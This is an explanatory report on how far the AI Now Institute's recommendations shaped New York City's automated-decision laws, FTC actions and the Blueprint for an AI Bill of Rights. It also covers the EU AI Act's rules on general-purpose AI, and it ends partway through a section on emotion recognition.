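# How far the AI Now Institute's recommendations entered policy in New York, Washington and the European Union

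## AI Now's recommendations and New York City's task force on automated decisions

The AI Now Institute is a research organisation in New York that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence and the power of the companies that sell it. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, then at Google, founded it at New York University in 2017. The first report in its series, from 2016, came out of a symposium the two ran with the Obama White House before they founded the institute. Annual reports followed until 2019, mostly about how automated systems affected people in courts, schools, benefit offices and workplaces. The later reports, *Confronting Tech Power* (2023) and *Artificial Power* (2025), focus on the companies' hold on data, computing capacity and politics. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West now run the institute. Both advised the Federal Trade Commission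 before they took over.

A handful of AI Now's dozens of recommendations had a real chance of becoming policy in New York, Washington or Brussels. AI Now recommended that public agencies assess automated systems before using them, publish a list of their systems, and answer to an independent overseer. It wanted regulators to apply competition and consumer-protection law to the large AI companies, and the EU to place duties on developers of general-purpose AI, which other firms build into their own products. It also recommended that governments halt facial recognition in sensitive settings, ban affect recognition (software that claims to read emotion or character from a face, voice or body) in important decisions, and limit the building of data centres.

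Showing that AI Now contributed to a law is harder than finding a law that resembles one of these recommendations. The best evidence is a statute or official paper that copies AI Now's wording or cites its work. An official's acknowledgment of the institute's advice is also evidence, and it is stronger if the official says what the advice changed. Staff who leave AI Now for government provide another link, although their presence does not prove that their views prevailed. A measure with any of these links counts as uptake, while one that only resembles a recommendation is a parallel outcome. Parallel outcomes are bound to be common, because AI Now has many allies and some of its proposals were circulating before it adopted them.

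### The algorithmic impact assessment

AI Now made its most detailed proposal for public agencies in April 2018, when Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker published *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. They borrowed the idea from environmental and privacy law, which requires agencies to study a project's likely effects before it goes ahead.

The procedure begins before the agency buys or builds a system. The agency publishes its definition of an automated decision system (ADS), meaning software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them, so that outsiders can see what the definition leaves out. It then assesses whom the proposed system might affect, whether errors or bias could harm some groups more than others, and what the agency would do about it. It also plans how independent researchers will get access to the system, since some harms appear only after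 months of use. Next, the agency gives public notice of the system, the self-assessment and the plan for outside review, invites comments, and answers them before posting the final assessment. People who think the assessment is inadequate, or who suffer a harm that the agency has failed to correct, can formally challenge it.

Reviewing a system before purchase matters because an agency that has already signed a contract and trained its staff has a strong incentive to find that the system is fine. Outside scrutiny matters for the same reason.

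### A disclosure bill becomes a task force

New York City's attempt to govern automated decision systems started without AI Now. On 24 August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill known as Int. 1696. Agencies that used algorithms to target services, impose penalties or police the city would have had to publish the source code and let members of the public inspect and test the systems. Vacca said he introduced the bill because he could not answer constituents who asked about the results these systems produced. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) gives the fullest history of what followed. Rashida Richardson edited it for AI Now as a shadow report, a review of an official process that outside groups publish alongside the government's own.

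In its 2017 report, published two months after the bill, AI Now called for core public agencies to stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot examine. Richardson lists nobody from the institute among the witnesses at the Council hearing of 16 October. She testified herself, on behalf of the New York Civil Liberties Union.

City officials said at that hearing that they doubted the bill was feasible, that it could endanger the security of city systems, and that people might "game" the systems once they understood them. The Council then redrafted the bill. One version would have created a task force and required the mayor to publish a list of every ADS in use, with its purpose and either a plan for releasing technical details or the reasons for withholding them. By 7 December, only the task force remained in the bill. The Council passed it 47–0 four days later, and in January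 it became Local Law 49 of 2018 without Mayor Bill de Blasio's signature.

The law gave the task force 18 months to advise on six matters: which systems to cover, how a person could get an explanation of a decision, how to detect disproportionate effects on protected groups, what to do for people harmed, what to publish, and whether the city could archive its systems. Under the statute's last clause, reprinted in the task force's final report (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019), nobody had to follow the advice, or disclose proprietary information or anything that would interfere with police operations.

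AI Now's first documented influence was on the task force's membership. On 22 January 2018 a coalition of advocates and researchers, including AI Now staff, sent de Blasio a letter suggesting appointees. When he announced the task force in May, six of the participants had been on the coalition's list, by Richardson's count. They included Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist; Khalil Cumberbatch of the Fortune Society, which helps people leaving prison; and Whittaker. The matching appointments are decent evidence that the letter had a modest influence, but Vacca had sent the mayor his own list in December, so some of the six may owe their places as much to him.

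The coalition got people onto the task force, but that did not get its ideas adopted. In August 2018 it sent the task force a proposed definition of an automated decision system (ADS), recommendations on each part of the law, and the names of more than 127 organisations and experts to consult. The chairs thanked the coalition but, according to Richardson, never followed up.

The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force spent much of its first year on how to define an automated decision system. Local Law 49 covered any computerised algorithm used "to make or assist in making decisions", and the task force reasonably objected that this might include an employee adding up a column in a spreadsheet. The shadow report's definition is no narrower, but it allows an agency to exclude trivial tools, such as short-lived Excel formulae, if the agency publishes what it has excluded and why,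 and lets the public contest the exclusion.

A more serious dispute was over access to information about the systems themselves. On 4 April 2019 the task force's chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, told the Council's technology committee that the city did not plan to produce a list of its systems, either for the public or for the task force. The chairs also conceded that, after almost a year of work, the task force had not looked at any New York system. Two academic members, Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, gave joint testimony that day, and according to Richardson, a member from outside government told the committee that the city was reluctant to share what the task force needed. A week later AI Now published its own chart of systems known to be in use in New York and elsewhere, compiled from press coverage and public documents.

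The city argued in its defence that systems were hard to identify because their definition was unsettled, and that showing them to task force members raised legal, privacy, proprietary and security problems. The task force eventually reviewed only four systems, from the transport, police, education and fire departments, though its advice was for the whole of city government.

### Two reports, three disagreements

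De Blasio released the official report on 19 November 2019, and AI Now published the shadow report on 4 December. The shadow report's contributors, who came from AI Now, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, the Brennan Center and other groups, wrote it in anticipation of the official report, which they did not formally review. The two can still be compared because both follow the questions in Local Law 49.

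The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force recommended that agencies report information about their highest-priority systems to a central office, which would publish it "where legally permissible" after an internal legal and security review. Agencies would report lower-priority systems later, as resources allowed. Richardson and her contributors wanted every agency's systems listed online and in print at public library branches, with an account of what each one does, whom it affects and how to contest its decisions, along with technical material that could include source code. They wrote that there should be "no exceptions", although they would require an agency that withheld details to justify doing so in writing to the Council and the city comptroller. Both proposals therefore allowed some secrecy, but they differed over who had to make the case.

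The shadow report cites AI Now's 2018 framework and recommends that the city require an impact assessment, with public comment, before an agency acquires or develops a system. If a system in use proves discriminatory, the agency should stop using it at once where a comparable manual process exists. Otherwise it should announce a redesign and involve the affected community within 90 days. The official report also proposes a reasonable but limited assessment process, in which agencies would compare outcomes and error rates across the populations affected. The process is internal and applies to systems that the central office has marked as priorities, and outsiders contribute only where this is legally permissible and "operationally feasible". The official report lists pre-deployment assessments among the things agencies might report on, but does not require agencies to carry them out. Its remedy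 for a system found to do harm is a prompt meeting of the appropriate officials.

For oversight, the task force proposed an "Organizational Structure" inside city government to write guidelines, advise agencies and take questions from the public. Some members wanted it to have enforcement and compliance powers, but others disagreed, and the proposal left those powers out. The shadow report calls on the Council to create a permanent independent body that could enforce the rules against agencies, and to let injured people sue.

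In their opening letter, the three chairs called the result "a set of consensus-based recommendations". The body of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force report explains that when members disagreed, they sometimes reached consensus by choosing general wording over specific proposals. It records divisions over the definition, the amount of detail to publish, the review of real systems and the powers of the new office. Whittaker publicly dissented by endorsing the shadow report, which identifies her as a member of the task force. She was the only one of its 17 ordinary members to do so, though Albert Fox Cahn, who had taken part in 2018 for a Muslim civil rights group, was among the contributors. Unhappiness with the process was evidently more widespread than support for AI Now's alternative.

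The official report acknowledges AI Now as one of seven organisations that submitted comments to the public forums. The task force collected more than 400 recommendations and did not say who had made which ones. The acknowledgement shows that AI Now had contact with the task force, but not that the task force adopted its recommendations. On the three points above, there was little for AI Now to take credit for.

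### From an officer to an office

The city's 2019 measure was smaller than even the official proposal. In an executive order issued with the report, de Blasio established one algorithms management and policy officer within the Mayor's Office of Operations. City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* reports that the city cut the post in 2022, under Mayor Eric Adams, and gave its duties to the new Office of Technology and Innovation.

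The proposal for a public list of automated systems fared better. A week after the official report appeared, Peter Koo, Vacca's successor as chair of the technology committee, introduced a bill requiring agencies to report each year on the automated systems they use. It became Local Law 35 of 2022. Richardson had testified for AI Now before Koo's committee that April, and Koo had then sent the task force's chair detailed written questions. But the Council's draft of autumn 2017 had already included a public list, before the coalition wrote its first letter. No citation or statement from Koo links the law to AI Now, so it is best treated as a parallel outcome, despite the institute's contact with his committee.

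The list is also weaker than the one the shadow report recommended, because it depends on what agencies choose to report. The edition covering 2025 shows three tools for the police, five for the fire department, seven for the public schools and none for the housing authority (New York City, 2026). The total was a record, according to the Office of Technology and Innovation. At a Council hearing, an official said that one employee, the algorithms reporting manager, was dedicated to the work and that colleagues helped as needed (citymeetings.nyc, *Q&A on OTI staffing for Local Law 35 and AI initiatives*, 2024). Government Technology reported that the Council considered compliance inconsistent.

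That dissatisfaction contributed to the GUARD Act, a package of three bills that the Council passed unanimously on 25 November 2025. The main bill, which Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez introduced in February 2024, creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), the office is to assess the risks of algorithmic tools before agencies deploy them, receive comments and complaints from the public, and take corrective action. One companion bill requires the office to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed, and the other requires it to set basic standards for AI that affects the public. All three became law, and intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025* lists them as numbers 188, 193 and 195.

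Six years later, the city has, on paper, a counterpart to each of the shadow report's main demands, though some match only loosely. The published list covers only AI systems that the office has already assessed. The bill's summary provides for public comment on tools that an agency uses but does not mention a comment period before purchase, which was central to AI Now's design. The New York City Council (2025) described the office as independent, but its independence will depend largely on how the mayor's administration sets it up. City & State reported that at a hearing in October 2025, Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project objected that the bills did not specify the standards for use or the criteria for audits.

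Maestro's organisation had contributed to the shadow report in 2019, so the old coalition was still active. But AI Now is not named in the New York City Council's summary of the package, the published summary of Gutiérrez's bill or City & State's account of its passage, which traces the effort back through Local Law 35 to the task force. On that evidence, the GUARD Act is a parallel outcome, though it grew out of a process in which AI Now was heavily involved.

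That winter Kak, another contributor to the shadow report, served on the transition team of Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams as mayor in January 2026. Her role cannot explain the GUARD Act's contents, because Gutiérrez's bill was almost two years old by then and the Council had voted while Adams was in office. It could have affected how quickly the new administration carried out the law, but the results so far are meagre. The office was due by June 2026. City Hall said in July that the work was moving ahead and that the budget allowed for six positions, but at the end of August City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reported no further announcement about the office's plans or work.

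State comptroller Tom DiNapoli conducted the audit in that headline to check whether the city had followed his 2023 recommendations. Smart Cities Dive reported that the city had "partially implemented" all three and still lacked both requirements for approving AI tools and procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias. DiNapoli also found that the city had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use. Vacca's colleagues had drafted a requirement for a very similar inventory in autumn 2017.

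## AI Now staff at the Federal Trade Commission and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

AI Now argued its case in New York mostly from outside city government, but in Washington its leaders worked inside a regulator for about a year. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal consumer-protection law and shares enforcement of competition law with the Justice Department, so it could act on much of what AI Now wanted done about large AI companies. On 19 November 2021 the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, announced that Whittaker, Kak and Myers West were joining the agency, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) reported.

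Whittaker was then AI Now's faculty director, Kak its director of global policy and Myers West a research scholar there. The FTC announced that Whittaker would be senior adviser on AI to the chair, and that Kak and Myers West would be senior advisers on AI. They were to work with the agency's technologists in an "informal AI Strategy Group" within the Office of Policy Planning, which helps the commission develop long-range initiatives.

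In a September 2022 reply to Republican senators, Khan wrote that the FTC's unpaid consultants could write memos, help plan information sessions, summarise technical research for the teams working on cases, and question engineers at the companies involved directly. Kak and Myers West were almost certainly among them. Fox News' *Biden admin agency quietly leaned on Soros and other billionaire-backed groups* reported that the FTC amended both women's job descriptions in August 2022 to add support for "cases and enforcement matters", and Khan sent the senators amended descriptions for all her unpaid consultants a few weeks later.

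None of the three stayed long at the FTC. Kak finished her term in 2022, according to the AI Now Institute, and returned to the institute as co-executive director that September, according to InfluenceWatch. Whittaker became president of the messaging service Signal the same month. Myers West had left the FTC by July 2023, when a press item on the institute's website called her a former FTC adviser. The agency also appointed AI Now staff Alejandro Calcaño and Varoon Mathur as advisers, according to Fox News, which does not say when they served. Richardson, who edited the shadow report, became an attorney adviser at the FTC in 2022, about two years after leaving AI Now.

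### Four FTC actions

In August 2022 the FTC asked for public comment on whether to write rules for "commercial surveillance", meaning the collection and sale of data about people. It also sought comment on automated decisions and discrimination, which AI Now had published on for years. The notice is the only one of the four FTC actions under Khan closest to AI Now's recommendations that clearly overlapped with the advisers' service. In *Questions for the Record*, Khan (2022) told senators that the proceeding covered workers as well as shoppers, and that her staff would draw on public comments, past enforcement and the agency's studies of companies. She did not mention the advisers in that answer. The notice counts as uptake only in the weakest sense, because people from AI Now were at the agency when it came out.

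The timing is more suggestive for the policy statement on biometrics, which the FTC adopted in May 2023 to explain how the law on unfair and deceptive practices applies to data such as face scans and voiceprints. AI Now had called for stricter regulation of biometric data in a report that April, and Fox News reported the two dates together. But a month is little time for a federal commission to draft and adopt a policy statement, so the work had probably begun before the report appeared. Kak and Whittaker had left the agency by then, and Myers West may have left too. A more obvious explanation for the agency's interest is also available in Alvaro Bedoya, a specialist in facial recognition who joined as a commissioner in 2022. By the time Khan hired the AI Now researchers, Bloomberg Law had linked his nomination to a likely focus on that technology.

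Bedoya is also a better explanation for the Rite Aid order. In December 2023 the FTC announced a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The agency alleged that Rite Aid had used the technology in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to identify suspected shoplifters, that it had produced thousands of false matches, and that these were more likely in Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in white ones. The order imposed on one company roughly what AI Now wanted governments to impose in sensitive settings generally. However, all three advisers had left by then, and the conduct had ended before any of them arrived.

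They had also left by January 2024, when the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about the cloud companies' investments in AI developers. *Confronting Tech Power* had argued the previous spring that a few firms were gaining control of AI because they controlled computing capacity. Khan had made her name as an antitrust scholar with an article on Amazon, so she probably did not need AI Now to interest her in that subject.

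Fox News had good reason to look for AI Now's influence on these decisions. It found that in at least two web posts in 2023 and one report to Congress in 2022, the FTC had credited former advisers from the institute with helping on policy and messaging. Those credits show that the advisers contributed to the agency's work, but Fox News's only evidence linking them to the biometrics statement was the dates, and its article does not connect them to Rite Aid. The Rite Aid order and the partnerships inquiry are best treated as parallel outcomes, and the biometrics statement probably is one too.

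### The critics and the inspector general

Critics charged more broadly that Khan had brought an advocacy group into a law enforcement agency. Fox News reported that everyone then listed as a team member on AI Now's website had advised the FTC in recent years, and that the institute's four listed donors included George Soros's Open Society Foundations and the Omidyar Network. The FTC declined to comment on the article, and AI Now did not respond. In *Beware of Unpaid Consultants In Federal Agencies* (2023), an opinion piece in RealClearMarkets, Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute argued that if the consultants' services mattered that much, the agency should have hired them as full-time employees.

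By then the critics could cite a 2022 audit of the unpaid consultant programme by the FTC's inspector general. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Under Khan Faulted by Watchdog on Hiring Unpaid Experts* (2022) reported that the practice began late in the first Trump administration and that Khan expanded it. According to the FTC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022), the audit found that the programme lacked a comprehensive system of controls and that the agency chose its consultants without uniformity or transparency. The inspector general recommended written limits on the work, an individual agreement for each consultant and a standard recruitment process. The report's summary of the audit names no one, but the AI Now advisers fit its description of the consultants.

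The inspector general did not find that a consultant had set policy, but wrote that some of the job descriptions approached "a 'policy' function reserved for federal employees only". Eight Republican senators quoted this passage of the audit to Khan in a letter published by Senator Lee's office (2022). They also complained of 14 unpaid consultants in the Office of Policy Planning. Khan answered that there were nine, and that the other five were staff on loan from elsewhere in government or on similar placements. In October the House Oversight Committee announced a further request for documents in *Comer, Oversight Republicans Question FTC Over Use of Unpaid Consultants* (2022).

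Khan said in her defence that the consultants gave advice and that only the commissioners set general policy. The consultants reported to FTC managers, disclosed their finances confidentially, took ethics training and signed nondisclosure agreements. She also said the agency needed technical expertise it lacked.

That answers the legal complaint well. It answers the political complaint less well, because advice can shape a decision without leaving a trace, and Khan confirmed that the agency had approached people directly instead of advertising the posts. But choosing advisers for their known views is ordinary practice in Washington. In February 2025, Axios reported that Khan's Republican successor, Andrew Ferguson, had picked a former Heritage Foundation researcher and critic of "Big Tech" as the FTC's chief technology officer.

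### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, the White House's main statement on AI and civil rights, came out on 4 October 2022. It is a 73-page white paper from the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, three officials there, set out its five principles when they announced it. Automated systems should be safe and effective, and should not discriminate. People should be protected from abusive data practices, know when a system is in use and how it affects them, and be able to opt out, where appropriate, and reach a human being who can fix problems.

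In a legal disclaimer, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy stated that the Blueprint was non-binding and not government policy. The office added that notice might be inappropriate in some law enforcement work, one of the areas where AI Now most wanted disclosure.

The Blueprint's recommendations overlap considerably with AI Now's. The Blueprint recommends testing before deployment and an independent evaluation in the form of an "algorithmic impact assessment", made public whenever possible. AI Now had used that name for its own proposal in 2018. By 2022, however, the term had spread well beyond the institute, and Canada already required its federal departments to complete an assessment with the same name. The Blueprint left out the most forceful parts of AI Now's programme: the independent overseer, the halt to facial recognition and the ban on affect recognition.

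Two people connect AI Now to the Blueprint. Richardson joined the science office as a senior policy adviser for data and democracy in July 2021, after fellowships elsewhere. She was there when work on the Blueprint began but moved to the FTC before it was finished. Alondra Nelson, who led the effort as the office's deputy director, had personally endorsed AI Now's shadow report in 2019, so she knew the institute's case for public assessments. By the test used for New York, the Blueprint therefore counts as uptake, but neither connection shows which passages, if any, were influenced by AI Now.

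Many others contributed to the Blueprint. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who spent 15 months at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Hendrix (2022) in an interview, *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, that a whole team worked on the text and that it took time to make sure everyone in the government was comfortable with it. The office published a list of the outsiders it had heard from. Its request for information on biometrics drew 130 responses, including from Google, Microsoft, Palantir and Clearview AI, and officials held meetings with Meta, DeepMind and the US Chamber of Commerce, among others. AI Now is listed among neither the respondents nor the groups officials met. The only person named with an AI Now affiliation is J. Khadijah Abdurahman, a fellow also affiliated with two universities, who spoke on one of six public panels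 alongside the chief executive of the identity-checking company ID.me.

AI Now's allies were better represented, with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the New York Civil Liberties Union both answering the request for information. The general principles were also widely shared by then. Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* pointed to earlier sets from IBM, the EU and the Vatican.

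### How far agencies followed it

In *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024) examined whether the Blueprint changed anything in its first year. Starting in October 2023, they searched the public records of the 15 federal departments for mentions of the Blueprint by name and for work in line with its principles. They then checked whether that work had begun before the Blueprint or had another stated cause.

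Only five departments had mentioned the Blueprint: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve had done something that matched at least one of its principles, but much of this work had other origins. The health department had issued guidance on trustworthy AI in September 2021, and the Commerce Department's standards institute had started its framework for managing AI risks that July. When the Treasury appointed an official for responsible AI in December 2022, it cited an executive order that Donald Trump had signed two years earlier. Lage and colleagues suspected that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 did more than the Blueprint to prompt departments to act. They concluded that the Blueprint's impact was "limited to non-existent".

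The count of five is a minimum, since officials who follow voluntary guidance have no reason to cite it. Lage and colleagues acknowledged this, and said that a proper test would need interviews and a systematic look at independent agencies. A bigger problem with the timing is that they treated President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 as one of the documents that drew attention away from the Blueprint, when it was also the Blueprint's main route into binding policy. The order required the White House budget office to set minimum practices for federal AI that affects people's rights or safety, and identified several as derived from the Blueprint, including public consultation, checks for discrimination, notice, and human review of adverse decisions.

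The budget office carried out that instruction in March 2024 with memo M-24-10. Agencies had to complete an impact assessment for each such system by December or stop using it, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. Six years after AI Now published its proposal, much of the federal government had a binding requirement with the same basic idea. Official documents link that requirement to the Blueprint, but the evidence linking the Blueprint to AI Now consists of the roles of Richardson and Nelson and a shared term.

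### What survives

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the Blueprint is now an archived web page. In April 2025 the budget office replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which still requires agencies to complete an impact assessment before they deploy "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The assessment has to cover the system's purpose, the quality of its data and its likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and someone who did not work on the system has to review the assessment.

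The new memo dropped the separate duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements, as under Biden, and the reviewer can be a colleague from the same agency. Neither administration's memo included the public comment period or formal right of challenge that AI Now proposed in 2018. The FTC's compliance plans show the change in emphasis. *Compliance Plan for OMB Memoranda M-24-10* (Gray, 2024) began with strengthening AI governance, while *Compliance Plan for OMB Memoranda M-25-21* (Gray, 2025) began with driving AI innovation and removing barriers to its use.

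The public list of systems that AI Now wanted also exists at the federal level, but the institute had no visible role in creating it. In December 2020, Trump ordered agencies to compile inventories of their AI. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution told Hendrix that the first results were "really quite underwhelming".

Khan's AI work at the FTC has fared worse. The privacy rulemaking had not produced a proposed rule when she left in January 2025. *FTC Oversight Hearing* (VanDruff and Cahill, 2026) reports that Ferguson told senators in April 2026 that a Biden-era rulemaking on AI and algorithmic pricing would have cost too much, and that he did not see the agency as a general regulator of AI. The partnerships inquiry ended with a staff report three days before Trump took office. In March 2025, WIRED reported that the FTC had taken down blog posts critical of AI, Amazon and Microsoft. The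 watchdog group American Oversight cited the WIRED article when it requested the agency's emails.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the FTC to review Khan-era investigations and orders that might burden AI innovation. Myers West said the plan was "written by and for tech billionaires", according to the AI Now Institute. That December the FTC cited the plan when it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that the agency had accused of helping users produce fake reviews. The biometrics statement never bound companies by itself, so its effect depends on whether the commissioners bring cases that rely on it. The ban on facial recognition at Rite Aid no longer has practical importance because the chain went bankrupt again and closed its last stores in October 2025.

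## The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI

While the FTC had to apply existing law to AI companies, the EU was writing a new law. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended use. Systems for screening job applicants or assessing borrowers were high-risk, and their providers would have to document them and meet other requirements. Providers of most other AI systems would have few duties or none.

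Regulating AI by its intended purpose works reasonably well for a product with one purpose, but badly for general-purpose AI (GPAI), such as a large language model. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) examines the mismatch between "intended purpose", a standard notion in EU law, and models that have no specific purpose. A developer who specified no use was not responsible for high-risk uses. Article 28 of the draft made whoever adapted the model for a high-risk use responsible, so a small firm that built a hiring tool on a language model would have been responsible for flaws in a model whose training data it had never seen.

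In December 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a different negotiating position. It defined general-purpose systems broadly, as those meant for "generally applicable functions" such as recognising speech, translating or answering questions. The original providers of these systems would have their own duties, but the Council left the Commission to work out the details. Providers could avoid these duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in their instructions, provided they had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

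Large developers preferred to leave the duties with the firms that deploy the systems. They argued that risk depends on use, and that only the deployer knows what a model is doing, whom it affects and which safeguards would suit. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which TIME later published, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, though customers might put it to high-risk uses. Deployers do know more about the setting, but the argument is weak for defects already in the model when they receive it.

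### The April 2023 brief

AI Now and its allies focused on those defects in a brief published on 13 April 2023. According to the AI Now Institute, the lead authors were Kak and Myers West, Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation, Mehtab Khan of Yale and the independent researcher Zeerak Talat. Lina Khan had hired Kak and Myers West as FTC advisers in 2021. The Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* also lists Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gives the number of signatories as 57.

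*Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023), by Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, argued that lawmakers should define general-purpose AI broadly, to cover facial analysis and statistical models for allocating welfare benefits as well as chatbots. It said that these models carry inherent risks, which firms further down the supply chain cannot remove. It recommended that lawmakers regulate the whole product cycle, including development, and not let developers shed responsibility with a legal disclaimer. It also warned against narrow tests that would turn evaluation into a "superficial checkbox exercise", and called on lawmakers to consult civil society and independent researchers on what to use instead.

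The argument that general-purpose models are inherently risky rested on research showing that they could produce hate speech against minorities and reproduce phone numbers and medical documents from their training data. A firm that builds a product on such a model inherits these problems and usually cannot inspect the data that caused them. The original developer has access to that data and is often a large company with the money to inspect it.

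Gebru and colleagues therefore wanted the rules to cover how developers collect, clean and label data, and how they build, test and evaluate models. Developers would have to document this work and carry out due diligence before release, whatever uses they had in mind. In *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, Mehtab Khan told Hendrix (2023) that a regulator worried about mass copyright infringement, for example, could go back and check where a company got its data and on what licensing terms.

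Nine organisations signed the brief, including AlgorithmWatch and Data & Society. Whittaker signed as an individual, as did Venkatasubramanian and Sorelle Friedler, who had both worked on the Blueprint. More surprisingly, so did Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and several researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, groups better known for their concern with catastrophic risks. That breadth gave the brief more weight in Brussels, but it makes the five points harder to treat as AI Now's own.

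### The five points and the final Act

Parliament and the Council agreed on the Act in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. Article 53 of the Act gives every developer of a general-purpose AI model four main duties. The developer must keep technical documentation, including an account of training, testing and evaluation results, which regulators can request. It must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training.

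The Act meets the brief's demand for regulation at the development stage. Developers now have duties however their customers use the model, and the copyright policy and training summary address the questions in Mehtab Khan's example. For most models, though, the duties are largely paperwork. Developers of open-source models do not have to produce the two sets of documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk. The brief had not proposed that exemption, and Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) noted that the brief did not discuss open-source AI separately.

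The 2024 Act also meets the demand about disclaimers, because a developer can no longer avoid these duties by forbidding high-risk uses. Article 25 kept a narrower disclaimer for complete AI systems. If another firm turns such a system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to help that firm comply, but not if the provider had clearly ruled out that change.

The Act only partly addresses the inherent risks of general-purpose models. Developers must assess and reduce a model's risks only if it poses a "systemic risk", which the Act defines by the model's advanced capabilities and its possible effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to reduce the systemic risks they identify. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model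 against cyberattack.

Computing power is the main trigger for these extra duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetical steps. The Commission estimated that training at that scale costs tens of millions. It can also designate models that took less computation but have equivalent capabilities or impact. Models below the threshold can still cause the harms that Gebru and colleagues described, such as leaked personal data and biased output. Their developers have to document their evaluations, but the GPAI rules do not require them to fix the problems they find.

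The Act also partly meets the brief's call for a broad definition. Its wording is technology-neutral, but it requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks. Under its guidelines, the European Commission looks for models that took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images or video (*General FAQ*). That excludes most of the less prominent systems in the brief, such as a model for predicting health risks from hospital data. Myers West had told Hendrix that GPAI should include facial recognition services such as Amazon's Rekognition. Such services may still count as high-risk because of how customers use them, an approach the brief considered inadequate.

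The Act's rules on evaluation also partly match AI Now's recommendations. Article 55 calls for "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" without fixing a particular benchmark, much as AI Now advised in its brief. The Commission left the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with contributions from about 1,000 participants, including civil society groups, a process close to the wide consultation AI Now wanted. However, developers carry out the evaluations themselves, and the public has no right to see the results.

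### Whether the brief changed the law

The Act met two of the brief's points and partly met three, which is a better result than AI Now achieved in New York or Washington. However, it is much harder to show that the brief influenced the Act.

The debate over duties for original developers had begun before the brief appeared, but there was still time for the brief to affect the wording. The Council had put such duties into its text four months earlier. Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had circulated their own in March 2023, and the brief mentions reports that Parliament was considering them. Two committees approved Parliament's position on 11 May, four weeks after the brief came out, and the full Parliament followed on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

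The brief by Gebru and colleagues had recommended the Council's broad definition, but Parliament placed its main new duties on "foundation models", a narrower category of models trained on broad data at scale. Parliament's text came closest to the brief's recommendations by omitting the Council's disclaimer exception, but there is no sign that the brief was the reason.

The Act does not cite the brief, but this proves little about the brief's influence because EU laws rarely credit advocacy groups. An acknowledgement from a negotiator would be better evidence, but none is known.

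Other groups made similar arguments, some for longer, and have about as strong a claim as AI Now to have influenced the final text. In early 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2023), a British research body, published 18 recommendations for strengthening the Act, which it followed with work on foundation models. ALLAI's *General Purpose AI & Foundation Models* argued against excluding these systems from the law. In July 2023, the Future of Life Institute (2023), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, sent negotiators proposals on the definition, the supply chain and loopholes.

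ChatGPT is the strongest rival explanation for what Parliament did. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, less than a week before the Council adopted its position, which governments had been negotiating for months, so it cannot explain the Council's wording. But it made general-purpose models familiar to members of Parliament just as Parliament was settling its own text. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that the new models had brought "renewed urgency" to the question. Myers West told Hendrix that discussions about the brief began before ChatGPT's release, so the brief was not merely a reaction to the news. There is still no evidence in this that the brief influenced lawmakers, and the GPAI rules are best treated as a parallel outcome.

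### Emotion recognition

AI Now's 2019 annual report called on regulators to ban affect recognition in important decisions about people's lives, because the technology lacked a sound scientific basis. The report's examples were job interviews, insurance prices, assessments of patients' pain and students' performance at school. The Commission's 2021 draft contained no such ban. It treated some uses by police and border authorities as high-risk and otherwise mainly required that people be told about the system.

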